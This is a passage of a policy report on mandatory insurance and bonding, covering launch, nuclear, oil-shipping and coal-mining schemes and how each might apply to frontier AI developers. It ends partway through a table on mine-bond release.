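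The advisory committee, made up largely of launch companies, brokers and insurers, wants the FAA to adopt 1 in a million after all, which would cut the requirement in the example to $30 million. The committee also wants to keep the $3 million casualty value. Both proposals would hold down the launch companies' insurance costs. The companies point out that about 1,000 American launches since 1986 have injured no uninvolved member of the public. That good record can't settle a dispute about such small probabilities. Even if the true chance of an injury were 1 in 1,000 per launch, more than a third of all runs of 1,000 launches would have none.

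The committee's argument about insurance supply is stronger. It considers $300–400 million of cover per launch unreasonable and probably unachievable across the industry, because prices climb steeply as buyers approach the limit of what insurers can offer. Insurers also exclude nuclear material from space policies, and the committee proposes that the government pay such claims from the first dollar. Estimating the harm precisely therefore doesn't ensure that anyone will cover it.

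Outsiders have had difficulty checking the FAA's work. The agency refused the committee full access to its contractor's reports on the risk model. GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) found that the FAA's review of its method had not fully met Congress's requirements. Those requirements included showing that the method did not expose the government to greater costs or make companies buy unnecessary cover.

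### Applying the methods to a frontier developer

A flat sum for AI would be simple to administer, but a requirement of $1 billion might exclude a start-up and would hardly affect a developer with $100 billion. A sliding scale would need a measure to replace the tonnage used for ships, such as training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), revenue or users. For a developer that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, earns $50 billion a year and has 500 million users, rates of $1 billion per 10²⁶ operations, 10% of revenue or $10 per user would each set the requirement at $5 billion. These rates are arbitrary, and the three results match only because the example's figures were chosen to produce the same amount.

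The scales give different amounts for other companies. A rival that trained an equally large model and published it free of charge would owe $5 billion under the compute scale and nothing under the revenue scale. Nobody could count the model's users, since anyone can copy it. Another rival might reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute and owe only $500 million under the compute scale. A model still under test has no customers, though it could do harm if it escaped.

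Compute is a practical measure because a developer knows the figure before training ends, and an auditor could check it against records of chip use. But compute doesn't limit the damage a model can do in the way that a tanker's cargo limits the size of an oil spill. Revenue indicates what a developer can afford. The number of users is relevant to widespread small harms, such as bad financial advice, but one user may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

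Evaluated capability, meaning what a model can do in tests of dangerous skills, is closer to the cargo scale for trucks. The most hazardous cargo requires $5 million instead of $750,000, nearly seven times as much. Applying the same ratio to a base of $5 billion would give about $33 billion for a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, which is more than the $20 billion that Trout estimates insurers could provide. The ratio would be a guess, because nobody has established how much expected damage rises with a test score, or how much credit a developer should receive for its safeguards. Developers would also have a financial reason to make their models look weak in the tests. A law might use compute to decide which models need testing, and the test results to set the required amount.

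The estimated-cost method would work for a narrow set of duties. A developer that closed down might have to secure or delete its models, watch for stolen copies and help customers switch to other systems. If this took 100 specialists two years at $500,000 each per year, the bond would be $100 million. Contractors could price most of that work, but not the recovery of a model that had already spread across the internet. The bond also would not compensate victims.

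A worst-case rule would set the required amount at the damage expected if every safeguard failed. As with an assurance bond, that could be $1 trillion or more, which no developer could raise. Lawmakers could instead use the worst case only to place developers in bands, as they did for offshore oil, but experts would still have to agree on which scenarios were credible.

If a statute required developers to buy as much insurance as insurers will sell, the required amount would be about $20 billion. A regulator could check this figure by asking brokers and wouldn't need a theory of AI risk. But if insurers excluded AI catastrophes, as they exclude nuclear material on rockets, the required amount for those losses would be zero.

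Maximum probable loss fits frontier AI least well at present. Regulators could list possible accidents and put a value on each casualty, as they do for rocket launches, but they couldn't map who was exposed, because a cyberattack or an engineered disease doesn't follow a flight path. They also have nothing like the physics of falling debris to predict severity, particularly when a person or a model is choosing the targets. They would also have to decide what counts as one activity. Launch cover normally runs until 30 days after ignition or payload release, whichever is later, while a model may stay in use for years.

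The probabilities are the largest gap. The developer in the earlier example had a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. At a threshold of 1 in 10 million, its maximum probable loss would be at least $1 trillion, but a ceiling like the one for rockets would reduce the requirement to $500 million, or 0.05% of the damage. At a threshold of 1 in 50, the trillion-dollar loss would not count. Experts who agreed on everything but the probabilities could therefore produce very different sums, and for AI they disagree about whether the chance is nearer 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

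The method may work for smaller losses that resemble past events. For example, a regulator could model a cyberattack through a widely used AI system that cost 50,000 businesses $200,000 each, for a total of $10 billion, and check the cost per business against claims from earlier attacks. The FAA also sets the amount in each licence and can revise its estimate at any time before the licensed activity ends. This practice would be worth copying, because an AI regulator could then raise the amount when tests revealed a new danger, without waiting for Congress to amend a statute.

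## The record in nuclear power

American law requires reactor owners to buy the most insurance that private companies will sell. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country must help pay the rest. Congress set up the system in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could ruin them, and insurers had no record of reactor accidents to base prices on.

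Insurers jointly offered $60 million of cover, although they had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million. The government guaranteed another $500 million, and the Price-Anderson Act capped liability at the combined $560 million. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress for the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how payments from the industry replaced the government's guarantee after 1975. In November 1982 the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, which raised the available private funds above $560 million and ended the guarantee for large reactors.

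### Who pays at each level

The table combines figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Source of money | Amount for one accident | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance policy for the site | $500 million | Insurers |
| Retrospective premiums | Up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15.0 billion | All reactor owners |
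| Surcharge of 5% | Up to $7.9 million per reactor, or $0.75 billion | All reactor owners |
| Anything above $16.3 billion | Whatever Congress decides | Congress would have to find the money |

A retrospective premium is a payment that every company in an industry owes after an accident at any one of them. Reactor owners pay it only if the damage exceeds the site policy. That policy has a single $500 million limit for its whole life, according to *Insurance*, a page from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the pool that sells the cover. Legal costs and damages both count against the limit, whereas limits for hazardous-waste sites exclude legal costs. ANI has generally agreed to restore the amount used by earlier claims.

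The site policy covers everyone who may have contributed to the accident, except the federal government, so victims can collect from it whether the operator or a valve manufacturer was at fault. After a severe release of radiation, owners and insurers give up most of their legal defences, which amounts to strict liability. A federal court must approve a plan for sharing out the money before payments exceed 15% of the funds, so that early claimants can't exhaust them before slow-developing illnesses appear.

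Liability for a nuclear accident is capped at about $16.3 billion. Beyond that, *Title 42* of the U.S. Code commits Congress to take whatever action it finds necessary to provide "full and prompt compensation". Congress would have to pass a new law to do this, and the commitment sets no amount. Congress also kept the power to tax reactor owners to raise the money, so owners could end up paying more than the cap.

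Critics call the cap a subsidy, and its value depends on how likely very large accidents are. Arceneaux and colleagues collected worst-case estimates of damage outside the plant for eight reactors from their owners' licence renewal applications. The estimates ranged from $6 billion to $57 billion, and half exceeded the present cap. The highest was for an accident at the Fermi 2 reactor in Michigan with a yearly probability of about 1 in 140,000. The cap would relieve the industry of some $40 billion in that accident, so at that probability the subsidy is worth about $290,000 a year. If the true probability were 100 times higher, the subsidy would be worth $29 million a year for this one reactor.

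### How one accident costs every owner

Owners share the damage above $500 million equally among the 95 reactors, up to the maximum. For damage of D, each reactor therefore owes

min((D − $500 million) / 95, $165.9 million)

| Damage to the public | Site policy pays | Each reactor owes | Left to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $3 billion | $500 million | $26 million | Nothing |
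| $10 billion | $500 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $165.9 million | $33.7 billion |

After a $10 billion accident, a company with 20 reactors would owe $2 billion even if the accident happened at someone else's plant. The company that caused the accident would owe no more per reactor than the others. Owners don't have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so they would need five years to pay $100 million per reactor. The NRC can ask Congress to advance the money to victims in the meantime, and the owners would repay it with interest.

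Retrospective premiums give each owner little extra reason to be careful, but a large interest in whether the other owners are. Suppose each of the 95 reactors has the same yearly chance, p, of a $10 billion accident. The owner of a single reactor expects to pay 95p × $100 million, or p × $9.5 billion, a year. It would expect to pay the same amount if it alone were liable for all damage from its own reactor above its site policy. But with retrospective premiums, only p × $100 million of this depends on how well it runs its own reactor. The other 99% depends on the other 94 reactors.

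Owners still have a strong reason to prevent a meltdown, because it destroys their own plant. Cleaning up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what insurers spent on claims from the public. The NRC now requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged site. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the industry, sells this coverage. But a meltdown ruins the reactor whether or not the building around it contains the radiation, so property losses encourage owners to prevent meltdowns more than to limit the radiation that escapes. Arceneaux and colleagues acknowledge that an owner whose liability stops at a fixed sum has less reason to focus on the largest releases.

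No accident has yet triggered the retrospective premiums, so nobody knows how reliably owners would pay. After one accident, ANI would cover up to $30 million of missed payments, little more than one reactor's yearly instalment, and then recover the money with interest, much as a surety would. The NRC can guarantee the rest in return for a claim on the defaulting owner's plant and revenue. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* reviewed how the insurance requirements apply to the limited liability companies that own some plants. Such a company may have few assets besides its plant, which would be worth much less if an accident turned the public against nuclear power.

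### Selling cover without a loss history

Insurers could accept a nuclear risk that none of them could calculate because they divided it and limited each company's share. In 2019 American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) had 23 member companies, which kept 66% of the risk on each policy and passed 27% to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) and 7% to foreign reinsurers. The policy limit was then $450 million, so an average member stood to lose about $13 million on a site. Each member is liable only for its own share, even if another member fails.

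ANI's underwriters still set prices by judgment because there have been too few accidents to set them statistically. They consider a reactor's type, size, containment and operating history, as well as the people and property nearby. An owner with a good operating record pays less. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025.

Insurers know little about the risk when they set premiums, so they adjust the price later through refunds. About 75% of each standard premium goes into a reserve fund for claims, and ten years later owners receive a refund that depends on the whole industry's losses. Owners got back 92% of the reserve money they had paid in for 2008, but only about 22% for 1989. At the 2008 rate, an owner that paid a $1.1 million premium would recover about $760,000. Insurers can therefore charge a cautious price initially without keeping the excess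 if accidents are rare. They do keep the investment income from the fund, which provides about half of what they earn from this business.

So far, accidents and attacks have not reduced the amount of cover available. ANI raised its limit from $140 million to $160 million after Three Mile Island. Several members left after the attacks of September 11, 2001 because of the risk of terrorism, but ANI still raised the limit from $200 million to $300 million in 2003. Federal reinsurance helps it keep offering cover for terrorist attacks. One member left after the Fukushima accident in Japan, but the limit rose again in 2017. None of these events cost ANI anything close to a full policy limit, so they don't show how insurers would react to a very large payout.

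The site policy shrank after inflation, despite six decades with few large claims. The original $60 million was worth $546 million in 2019 dollars, but insurers offered $450 million in 2019. The growth in total cover came from the retrospective premiums.

ANI considers the liability cap essential to the arrangement. One of its representatives told a Senate hearing in 2002 that very few utilities would agree to pay without limit for accidents in other states. He had a commercial interest in keeping the cap, but the argument is plausible. An owner can plan for a maximum of $165.9 million per reactor, but could hardly plan for an unlimited share of the cost of another owner's accident. Channelling also matters to insurers, because separate policies for suppliers might all pay out for the same accident.

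### Three Mile Island and other claims

In March 1979, equipment failures, design problems and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Very little radiation escaped, and investigators detected no effects on the health of workers or the public. Insurers had $140 million of cover available. They opened a claims office within 24 hours of the governor advising pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area.

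The insurers' staff gave families money for food, lodging and travel and asked them to return what they didn't use, and they sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers later reimbursed lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families and settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. The accident cost the insurers about $71 million, of which $42 million went to claimants and $29 million to expenses.

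From 1957 to 2018, ANI received claims over 243 alleged incidents and spent about $522 million on them, including some claims on policies that the Price-Anderson Act doesn't require. Most claims came from workers, or from neighbours who blamed a plant's routine operation for illness or property damage. Claimants received only around $151 million, because about $371 million went on legal and other expenses. ANI says that the courts found no legal basis for most of the class actions. If so, the legal spending would have protected the fund for genuine victims.

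The record shows that compulsory cover can get money quickly to people who need it after a modest accident. It is much weaker evidence of how cover would perform in a catastrophe, because claims from Three Mile Island used only half of one site's policy.

### Insurers, the industry and the regulator

Reactor owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. INPO inspects its members' reactors with teams that include staff from other companies' plants. It grades each plant and gives the results to the owner's senior managers. We would expect this kind of mutual oversight from companies that have to pay for one another's accidents.

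However, retrospective premiums were probably not the main motive. They were already in force, but an owner owed at most about $5 million per reactor for someone else's accident at the time. Owners had much more to lose if a second meltdown led the public or the government to reject nuclear power altogether. Today's maximum of $165.9 million gives them a stronger financial reason to continue the inspections, though they still fear a public backlash.

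ANI's premiums are too low to explain much of the industry's spending on safety. The average premium for a single reactor is $1.1 million a year, so a 20% discount would save its owner only $220,000. ANI also considers a plant's regulatory performance when it sets the premium, so its assessment of safety is partly based on the NRC's work.

The NRC has much more power to make owners spend money. After Fukushima, it ordered owners of reactors of a similar design to install vents that would work in a severe accident, and every plant to fit instruments to measure the water level in its spent-fuel pools. The industry itself proposed one of the main improvements, keeping extra backup equipment at each plant and at two national centres. But it did so while the NRC was deciding what to require, and the NRC made the approach a binding rule in 2019.

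Researchers can't separate these influences as they could for Michigan's fuel tanks, because large American reactors have all had compulsory insurance and a federal regulator at the same time. Regulation and the owners' fear of losing their plants seem to have done the most to keep reactors safe. INPO probably helped, and the liability insurers contributed mainly by having money ready for victims.

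### Fukushima

Japan put no limit on a nuclear operator's liability but required financial security of only ¥120 billion, or about $1.1 billion, for each site. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three reactors melted down, and tens of thousands of people had to leave their homes.

The latest estimate of the Fukushima accident's total cost is ¥23.4 trillion, or about $156 billion at 150 yen to the dollar (Guava News, *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Estimated to Cost ¥23.4 Trillion*, 2026, summarising a Kyodo News article). Some estimates exceed $200 billion because they add costs such as replacing the electricity from idle reactors. Decommissioning the plant accounts for about ¥8 trillion (The Nation, *TEPCO books 903-B.-yen special loss over N-plant decommissioning*), and most of the rest is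 for compensation and for decontaminating the surrounding area. In its January 2026 business plan, TEPCO put its compensation bill at ¥13.67 trillion, about 114 times the sum it had to secure (summarised in Japan IR, *Tokyo Electric Power Company Holdings, Incorporated*, 2026).

Private insurers didn't provide even the ¥120 billion, because their policies excluded earthquakes and tsunamis. The state covered those risks under a separate agreement with the operator. For the rest, the government set up a public institution to lend TEPCO money. Other nuclear companies pay into the institution, and the government backed it with special bonds initially worth ¥5 trillion. In return, TEPCO had to cut its costs, cooperate with an investigation of its management and accept that compensation would have no upper limit.

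Claims Journal (2022), citing Japan's Board of Audit, reported that by April 2022 the government had provided ¥10.2 trillion in interest-free loans for compensation and clean-up. TEPCO is repaying the loans, but this may take more than 40 years. Even if it repays everything, the public will have borne the interest and the risk of default. At a rate of 1%, the interest on ¥10.2 trillion would be about ¥102 billion a year, nearly as much as the total TEPCO had to secure before the accident.

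TEPCO and its customers, other nuclear companies and taxpayers have therefore borne the cost. Japan charged other nuclear companies for TEPCO's accident, as the Price-Anderson Act would, but arranged this only after the disaster. The managers in charge have so far not had to pay. In 2022 a court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO ¥13 trillion in a shareholder lawsuit, but the Tokyo High Court overturned the order in 2025 because it found that they could not reasonably have predicted the tsunami.

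Unlimited liability did not prevent the Fukushima accident, but one case can't show that a liability cap and more insurance would have. Japan's safety rules were also weaker than American rules in some respects. They included no clear guidance on tsunamis and did not require operators to plan for a complete loss of power. Arceneaux and colleagues caution that American rules might not have prevented the disaster either.

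The American system would have provided much more private money, though still too little. Fukushima's cost, excluding decommissioning, is about $103 billion. One accident in the United States would make $16.3 billion available, or 16% of that. The Congressional Research Service calculates that radioactive releases from three reactors at one site would raise the limit to $47.8 billion, with a full set of retrospective premiums for each reactor. That would still leave more than half of a cost like Fukushima's to Congress.

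### What carries over to frontier AI

The leading AI developers resemble reactor owners in two ways. They are few, so an insurer could study each one closely, and an accident at one company could bring restrictions on them all. Nuclear power also shows that insurers can sell cover without a history of losses, which answers part of Schwarcz and Wolff's objection that insurers lack the data to price AI risk. Nuclear insurers lacked such data too, and relied on small shares of the risk, a liability cap and refunds. But they did not become good at pricing catastrophes or offer sums close to the possible damage, and the regulator did most of the checking.

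Pooled liability, which some proposals for AI law borrow from the Price-Anderson Act, would work differently with only a few members. If an accident caused a $10 billion loss and insurance covered the first $500 million, five developers sharing the rest would each owe $1.9 billion. Each developer would bear a fifth of the shared cost of its own accident, compared with about 1% for a reactor owner, so it would have more reason to be careful. It would also have only four rivals to monitor. But five companies can't spread a loss as widely as the owners of 95 reactors. A $1 trillion accident would cost each of them about $200 billion, twice the assets of the developer in the earlier example.

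The comparison is weakest on what the law covers. The United States has 94 licensed reactors at 54 sites, according to Legis1, and an inspector can visit each one. An AI model has no fixed location, since copies can run in many data centres at once. Even for reactors, the amount owed can depend on how the law defines a unit. Six 120-megawatt reactors at one site count as a single reactor, so their operator would owe at most $165.9 million after an accident elsewhere. Without that rule, it would owe up to $995.6 million. AI developers would have similar arguments over whether several versions of a model were one model or many.

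Engineers can also roughly estimate the limits of physical damage from a reactor. A plant holds a known amount of radioactive material, and in an accident the wind would carry it over a particular area. Worst-case estimates for American reactors differ by a factor of about nine, compared with 1,000 for the AI estimates in the discussion of assurance bonds. AI accidents may also be linked, because a flaw shared by several developers' models could cause losses at all of them at once, just when each had to help pay for the others.

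Reactors also change slowly. An owner may run the same one for decades, which gives inspectors time to learn its weaknesses and makes a ten-year wait for a refund reasonable. A developer may replace its best model several times in a year, so by the time insurers had ten years of claims, much of what they had learned would be about systems no longer in use. The NRC faced a milder version of this problem when companies were starting to introduce new reactor designs. Mainly for that reason, it advised Congress to extend the Price-Anderson Act by only ten years instead of the usual 20 (Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021)). Congress extended it by 40 years, to the end of 2065 (Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024)). An AI law would need much more frequent review.

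## The record in oil shipping and offshore drilling

A nuclear reactor stays where inspectors can find it, but an oil tanker may belong to a company in one country, fly the flag of another and spill its cargo off the coast of a third. If the ship was the company's only asset, little may be left to compensate victims after it sinks. Countries therefore require proof of cover when a tanker comes into port.

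### How a tanker proves that it can pay

Most coastal countries follow the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, a treaty with 145 members as of March 2025, according to IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025). It makes a tanker's registered owner strictly liable for oil pollution, with a few exceptions such as war and sabotage. It also bars claims against the crew, the company that hired the ship and anyone trying to salvage the ship. An owner whose ship carries more than 2,000 tonnes of persistent oil, such as crude, must have insurance up to the liability cap. The ship needs a certificate of insurance to enter or leave a member's port, even if its flag state never joined the treaty.

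The United States did not join the international conventions on oil-spill liability and passed its own Oil Pollution Act in 1990, after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. Tankers need a certificate of financial responsibility from the US Coast Guard. The Act (text on FindLaw) lets owners qualify with insurance, a surety bond, a guarantee, a letter of credit or self-insurance. The Coast Guard can turn away or detain a ship without proof of cover, and the government can seize it. An owner without cover can therefore lose money on the current voyage, long before any court case about a spill.

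Both systems set the amount by gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume. For tankers between 5,000 and 140,000 tons, the international limit in special drawing rights is

4.51 million + 631 × (gross tonnage − 5,000)

The American limit for a large double-hulled tanker is the greater of $2,500 per ton or about $21.5 million, under the U.S. Coast Guard's *Consumer Price Index Adjustments of Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Limits* (2022). The table converts the international figures at the March 2025 exchange rate.

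| Gross tonnage | International limit | US limit from March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $6 million | $21.5 million |
| 100,000 | $86 million | $250 million |
| 200,000 | $119 million | $500 million |

Under the American rule, an owner of several ships needs security only for the ship with the highest liability. A company with 30 identical tankers can therefore show the same amount of security as a company with one.

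If a spill costs more than the international limit, a fund pays victims until the total reaches about $270 million. In the 33 countries that have joined a supplementary fund, the total can reach about $1 billion. The money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea. After a spill from the Marine Honour, they paid £30 million, or about two pence per tonne. The levy resembles a retrospective premium, except that oil buyers pay it instead of shipowners. Buyers choose which ships to hire, but they owe the same levy per tonne however safe those ships are.

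Victims can also claim directly from the insurer under both systems. An insurer can normally refuse to pay if its customer lied or missed a premium, but the Oil Pollution Act removes most of these defences. The insurer can still use any defence the shipowner would have had, or show that the owner caused the spill by wilful misconduct. Richard Hobbie, who ran an American pollution insurer, objected to this rule at a 1996 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Federal Requirements for Vessels to Obtain Evidence of Financial Responsibility* (1997). He said an owner might describe an oil barge as a harmless deck barge and pay a premium of $100 or $200, and the insurer would still owe $10 million if the barge broke in half. The rule is hard on insurers, but unlike people living along the coast, they have the chance to inspect a barge before covering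 it.

### The shipowners' insurers

Most tanker owners buy liability cover from a protection and indemnity (P&I) club, an insurer owned by the shipowners it covers. The clubs in the International Group of P&I Clubs cover about 90% of the world's tanker tonnage and share their largest claims. Gard, one of these clubs, gives the reinsurance terms for 2026–27 in *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year arranged through the International Group* (2025).

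| Part of a claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The shipowner's own club |
| $10 million to $100 million | All the clubs, through a pool |
| $100 million to $2.35 billion | Mainly outside reinsurers |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | Extra cover that the clubs buy jointly |

The clubs also own a captive insurer, Hydra, which keeps part of the risk. The clubs' lower limit for oil pollution was $500 million per spill in the mid-1990s and is now $1 billion.

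As in the nuclear industry, members have a financial interest in one another's safety. But the group's reinsurance charge depends only on a ship's type and size. The charge for a 100,000-ton crude tanker is about $58,000 a year, however well its owner maintains it. Any reward for being safer than other tankers has to come from the club's own premium.

### The dispute of 1994

The clubs' cover had satisfied earlier American rules, but the 1990 Act would have made them guarantors whom victims could sue directly. They refused to take on that role because they feared unlimited liability. The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper, reported in 1994 that the major clubs called the risks uninsurable. The Coast Guard disagreed. The Act limits a guarantor's liability to the amount it has guaranteed, according to Marine Link's *Tanker Escorts, COFRs Fill OPA 90 Agenda*. The Coast Guard issued its rule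 in July 1994 and gave tankers until 28 December to comply.

The clubs still refused to act as guarantors, and in December West of England repeated its refusal to its members in *OPA 90* (1994). Several companies had offered to take the clubs' place, but Maritime Reporter (1994) found that none had yet written a certificate. One of them, First Line, quoted a yearly charge of 50 cents per ton plus 25 to 40 cents per ton for each voyage. At those rates, the owner of a 100,000-ton tanker making ten voyages a year would have paid $300,000–450,000.

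First Line and a competitor, Shoreline, were ready by the deadline, and tankers continued to deliver oil. Chris Horrocks of the International Chamber of Shipping, which had warned against the rule, told the 1996 hearing that there had been "no train wreck". He knew of no disruption to oil supplies, though a handful of companies refused to carry heavy oils to the United States. The certificates cost the industry about $70 million a year, compared with the Coast Guard's worst-case forecast of $450 million.

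The price was low partly because the new guarantors took on little risk. First Line and Shoreline required their customers to keep their club insurance, and the clubs went on paying for spills. A guarantor would have to pay only if a club refused, for example because an owner had knowingly sent out an unseaworthy ship. By October 1996 Shoreline had backed 1,731 certificates and gone through its first year without a claim (Mulrenan, *Shoreline wins no-claims bonus*, 1996). The managers of three clubs helped set up another guarantor that November (UK P&I Club, *US Oil Pollution*, 1998).

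Lawmakers should therefore be sceptical when insurers warn that a rule will stop trade. The clubs did refuse to act as guarantors, as they had warned, but trade did not stop. However, the new companies that provided the guarantees only had to fill a small gap in an established system of insurance. AI has no equivalent of the clubs, so if today's insurers refused to cover AI catastrophes, a newcomer would have to take on the whole risk.

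Losing the underlying insurance is much more serious. In 2012, American and European sanctions denied club cover to tankers carrying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports fell sharply, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Insurers also withdrew war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. CSIS considers the withdrawal a major reason that shipowners avoided the strait, though missiles and mines would have deterred many anyway.

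The American certificates also favoured large companies. Winthrop Wyman told the hearing that his $50 million company, which moved oil from very large tankers into smaller ones, paid more than $1 million for certificates in 1995. A major competitor avoided the charge because it was rich enough to insure itself. Wyman wanted Congress to change the rule, so he had reason to stress the burden. Still, a similar exemption for rich AI developers would put start-ups at the same disadvantage.

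It is unclear whether the certificates made shipping safer. Daniel Sheehan, who ran the programme for the Coast Guard, said that inspectors were seeing better-maintained ships. But the same Act raised owners' liability and began phasing out single-hulled tankers, so the certificates may have contributed little to the improvement.

### Deepwater Horizon

The Oil Pollution Act also covers offshore drilling, where the financial security it requires is far below the possible damage. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and BP's well leaked into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. By 2018 BP put its total cost at about $65 billion, including clean-up, compensation and penalties.

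| | Amount | Share of BP's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Basic security for a well in federal waters | $35 million | 0.05% |
| Most security the government could require | $150 million | 0.23% |
| Cap on damages in 2010, not counting clean-up | $75 million | 0.12% |

The comparison slightly overstates the shortfall, because the security was never meant to pay fines. But BP spent about $14 billion on the clean-up alone, and the Act doesn't cap an offshore operator's clean-up costs. BP waived the cap on damages, which it would probably have lost anyway, since a court later found it grossly negligent.

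BP survived because it was one of the world's largest companies. It suspended its dividend, sold tens of billions of dollars of assets and paid some of its settlements over many years. An operator with $5 billion in assets could not have paid even for the clean-up. The maximum $150 million of insurance would have covered little of the cost beyond those assets, and victims and the government would have borne the rest.

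More required insurance might not have prevented this accident, because BP already had far more than $150 million to lose. As with Fukushima, the operator's exposure to a ruinous loss wasn't enough to prevent the accident. A higher requirement would matter more for a small company drilling an equally dangerous well.

Congress has left the $150 million ceiling in place. Regulators have raised the damages cap for inflation, but only to about $138 million as of the 2018 adjustment. Private victims of an offshore spill have a weaker right to sue the guarantor than victims of a tanker spill, because they can sue only if the operator files for bankruptcy or fails to pay because it is insolvent.

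### False and worthless certificates

A port can turn away a ship that has no insurance certificate, but it may accept a forged one. Western insurers won't cover many of the tankers that carry sanctioned Russian oil, and some of these ships have used forged papers. In 2025 Norway's financial regulator said that a small Norwegian firm, Romarine, had issued bogus insurance to dozens of tankers (Reuters, *Firm Issued Fake Insurance for Russian Oil Tankers, Norway’s FSA Says*, 2025). Journalists in Denmark and Norway counted at least 76 that had passed through NATO members' waters in the Baltic (Khomenko, *Russia’s Shadow Fleet Used Fake Insurance to Enter NATO Waters*). Authorities had checked and accepted the insurance papers of seven of these ships, partly because the firm had a Norwegian address (The Maritime Executive, *Norway Uncovers Russian Scheme for Marine Insurance Fraud*).

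Another supposed insurer, Seaguard P&I, soon appeared, supposedly based in the German town of Pinneburg. Insurance Journal's *Sanctioned Russian Oil Ships Using Fake Insurance, Ukraine Says* (2026) describes a certificate that Seaguard issued to the sanctioned tanker Paz. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service found no such company in Germany, and the address belonged to a block of flats. The Association of Reintegration of Crimea (2026), a Ukrainian campaign group, says more than twenty tankers had used Seaguard's certificates since September 2025. Both Ukrainian organisations have an interest in exposing Russian shipping, and no German authority has publicly confirmed the group's count.

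Many of these tankers also pass countries without stopping, so those countries can't enforce their rules by refusing entry. Several European states have begun boarding suspicious ships instead. If an uninsured tanker polluted the coast of a country in the international fund, the fund would have to pay, and oil buyers who had obeyed the rules would bear the cost. At a meeting in November 2025, the fund's director urged governments to check insurers as well as certificates, according to Comité Maritime International's *The IOPC Funds*.

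It is harder to pass off a sham insurer in the American system because the Coast Guard approves guarantors before accepting their guarantees. Sheehan said his examiners had read Shoreline's and First Line's reinsurance contracts. A company with only a website and someone else's address would be unlikely to pass that check.

### What could serve as the port for AI

An AI law could give victims the same right to claim directly from insurers. If a developer went bankrupt after misleading its insurer about safety tests, victims could still collect on the policy. Insurers would charge for this extra risk, or might refuse to take it, as the clubs did. To reassure them, the law could cap what a victim can collect from the insurer at the amount it has guaranteed.

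The nearest equivalent to a port is probably the data centre. Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model, and many rent them from cloud companies. The law could forbid cloud companies from supplying that much computing power to a developer without a valid certificate. The cloud company would check the certificate before training began, so money would also be in place for accidents during testing. But a developer with its own data centres would be checking its own certificate, so a regulator would have to inspect those sites or require a certificate when the developer bought the chips.

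A country could also require developers, including foreign ones, to show proof of financial security before selling access to a model there, just as ports require certificates from foreign ships. Business customers might help enforce the rule, since CSIS notes that they routinely refuse to deal with suppliers who can't prove they are insured. But this check would come too late for accidents during testing. It would also miss models published abroad for anyone to download, which could do harm in a country even if their developers never sought permission to operate there.

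Cloud companies and customers would have little reason to investigate an insurer's finances, and a cloud company would lose business by rejecting a certificate. A regulator should therefore approve the insurers and let anyone confirm online that a certificate is genuine. It should also avoid the American rule that lets the owner of several ships show security for only one. Two tankers rarely sink at once, but a flaw in one AI model may be present in every model the developer built from it.

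## The record in mining and oil wells

Surface coal mining always damages the land, whereas a tanker may never spill its cargo. Miners clear the vegetation, strip off the soil and blast away the rock above the coal. Restoring the land afterwards, which the industry calls reclamation, costs money and brings in no revenue, so a company that has sold its last coal saves money by walking away. The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 therefore requires coal companies to post a bond for this work before they dig.

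### The coal-mine bond

State agencies run most of the scheme, and a federal office supervises them. Under the eCFR's *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations*, a company must post its bond after the agency approves the mine and before it issues the permit. A company can bond a large mine one area at a time, but it can't disturb an area until the agency has accepted its bond.

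The agency sets the amount of the bond, starting from the company's own cost estimate and considering the terrain, geology, water and difficulty of replanting. The bond must be large enough for the agency to finish the reclamation itself, which can cost more than if the company did it. Kentucky's method left out the cost of moving equipment to and from the site, according to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018). The state raised its minimum bonds only after federal officials began to revoke its authority over the bonding part of the programme.

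A company can provide a surety bond or collateral, such as cash, government bonds, a letter of credit or a first mortgage on land. The agency discounts collateral for legal fees and possible falls in value. Some states also accept self-bonds, in which the company simply promises to pay.

The agency releases the bond in three stages. The table shows these stages for a mine with a $10 million bond, assuming replanting the site would cost $1 million.

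| Stage | What the company must do | What the agency releases | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Fill in the pit, reshape the land and control drainage | 60% | $6 million |
| II | Establish vegetation | All but the cost of replanting | $3 million |
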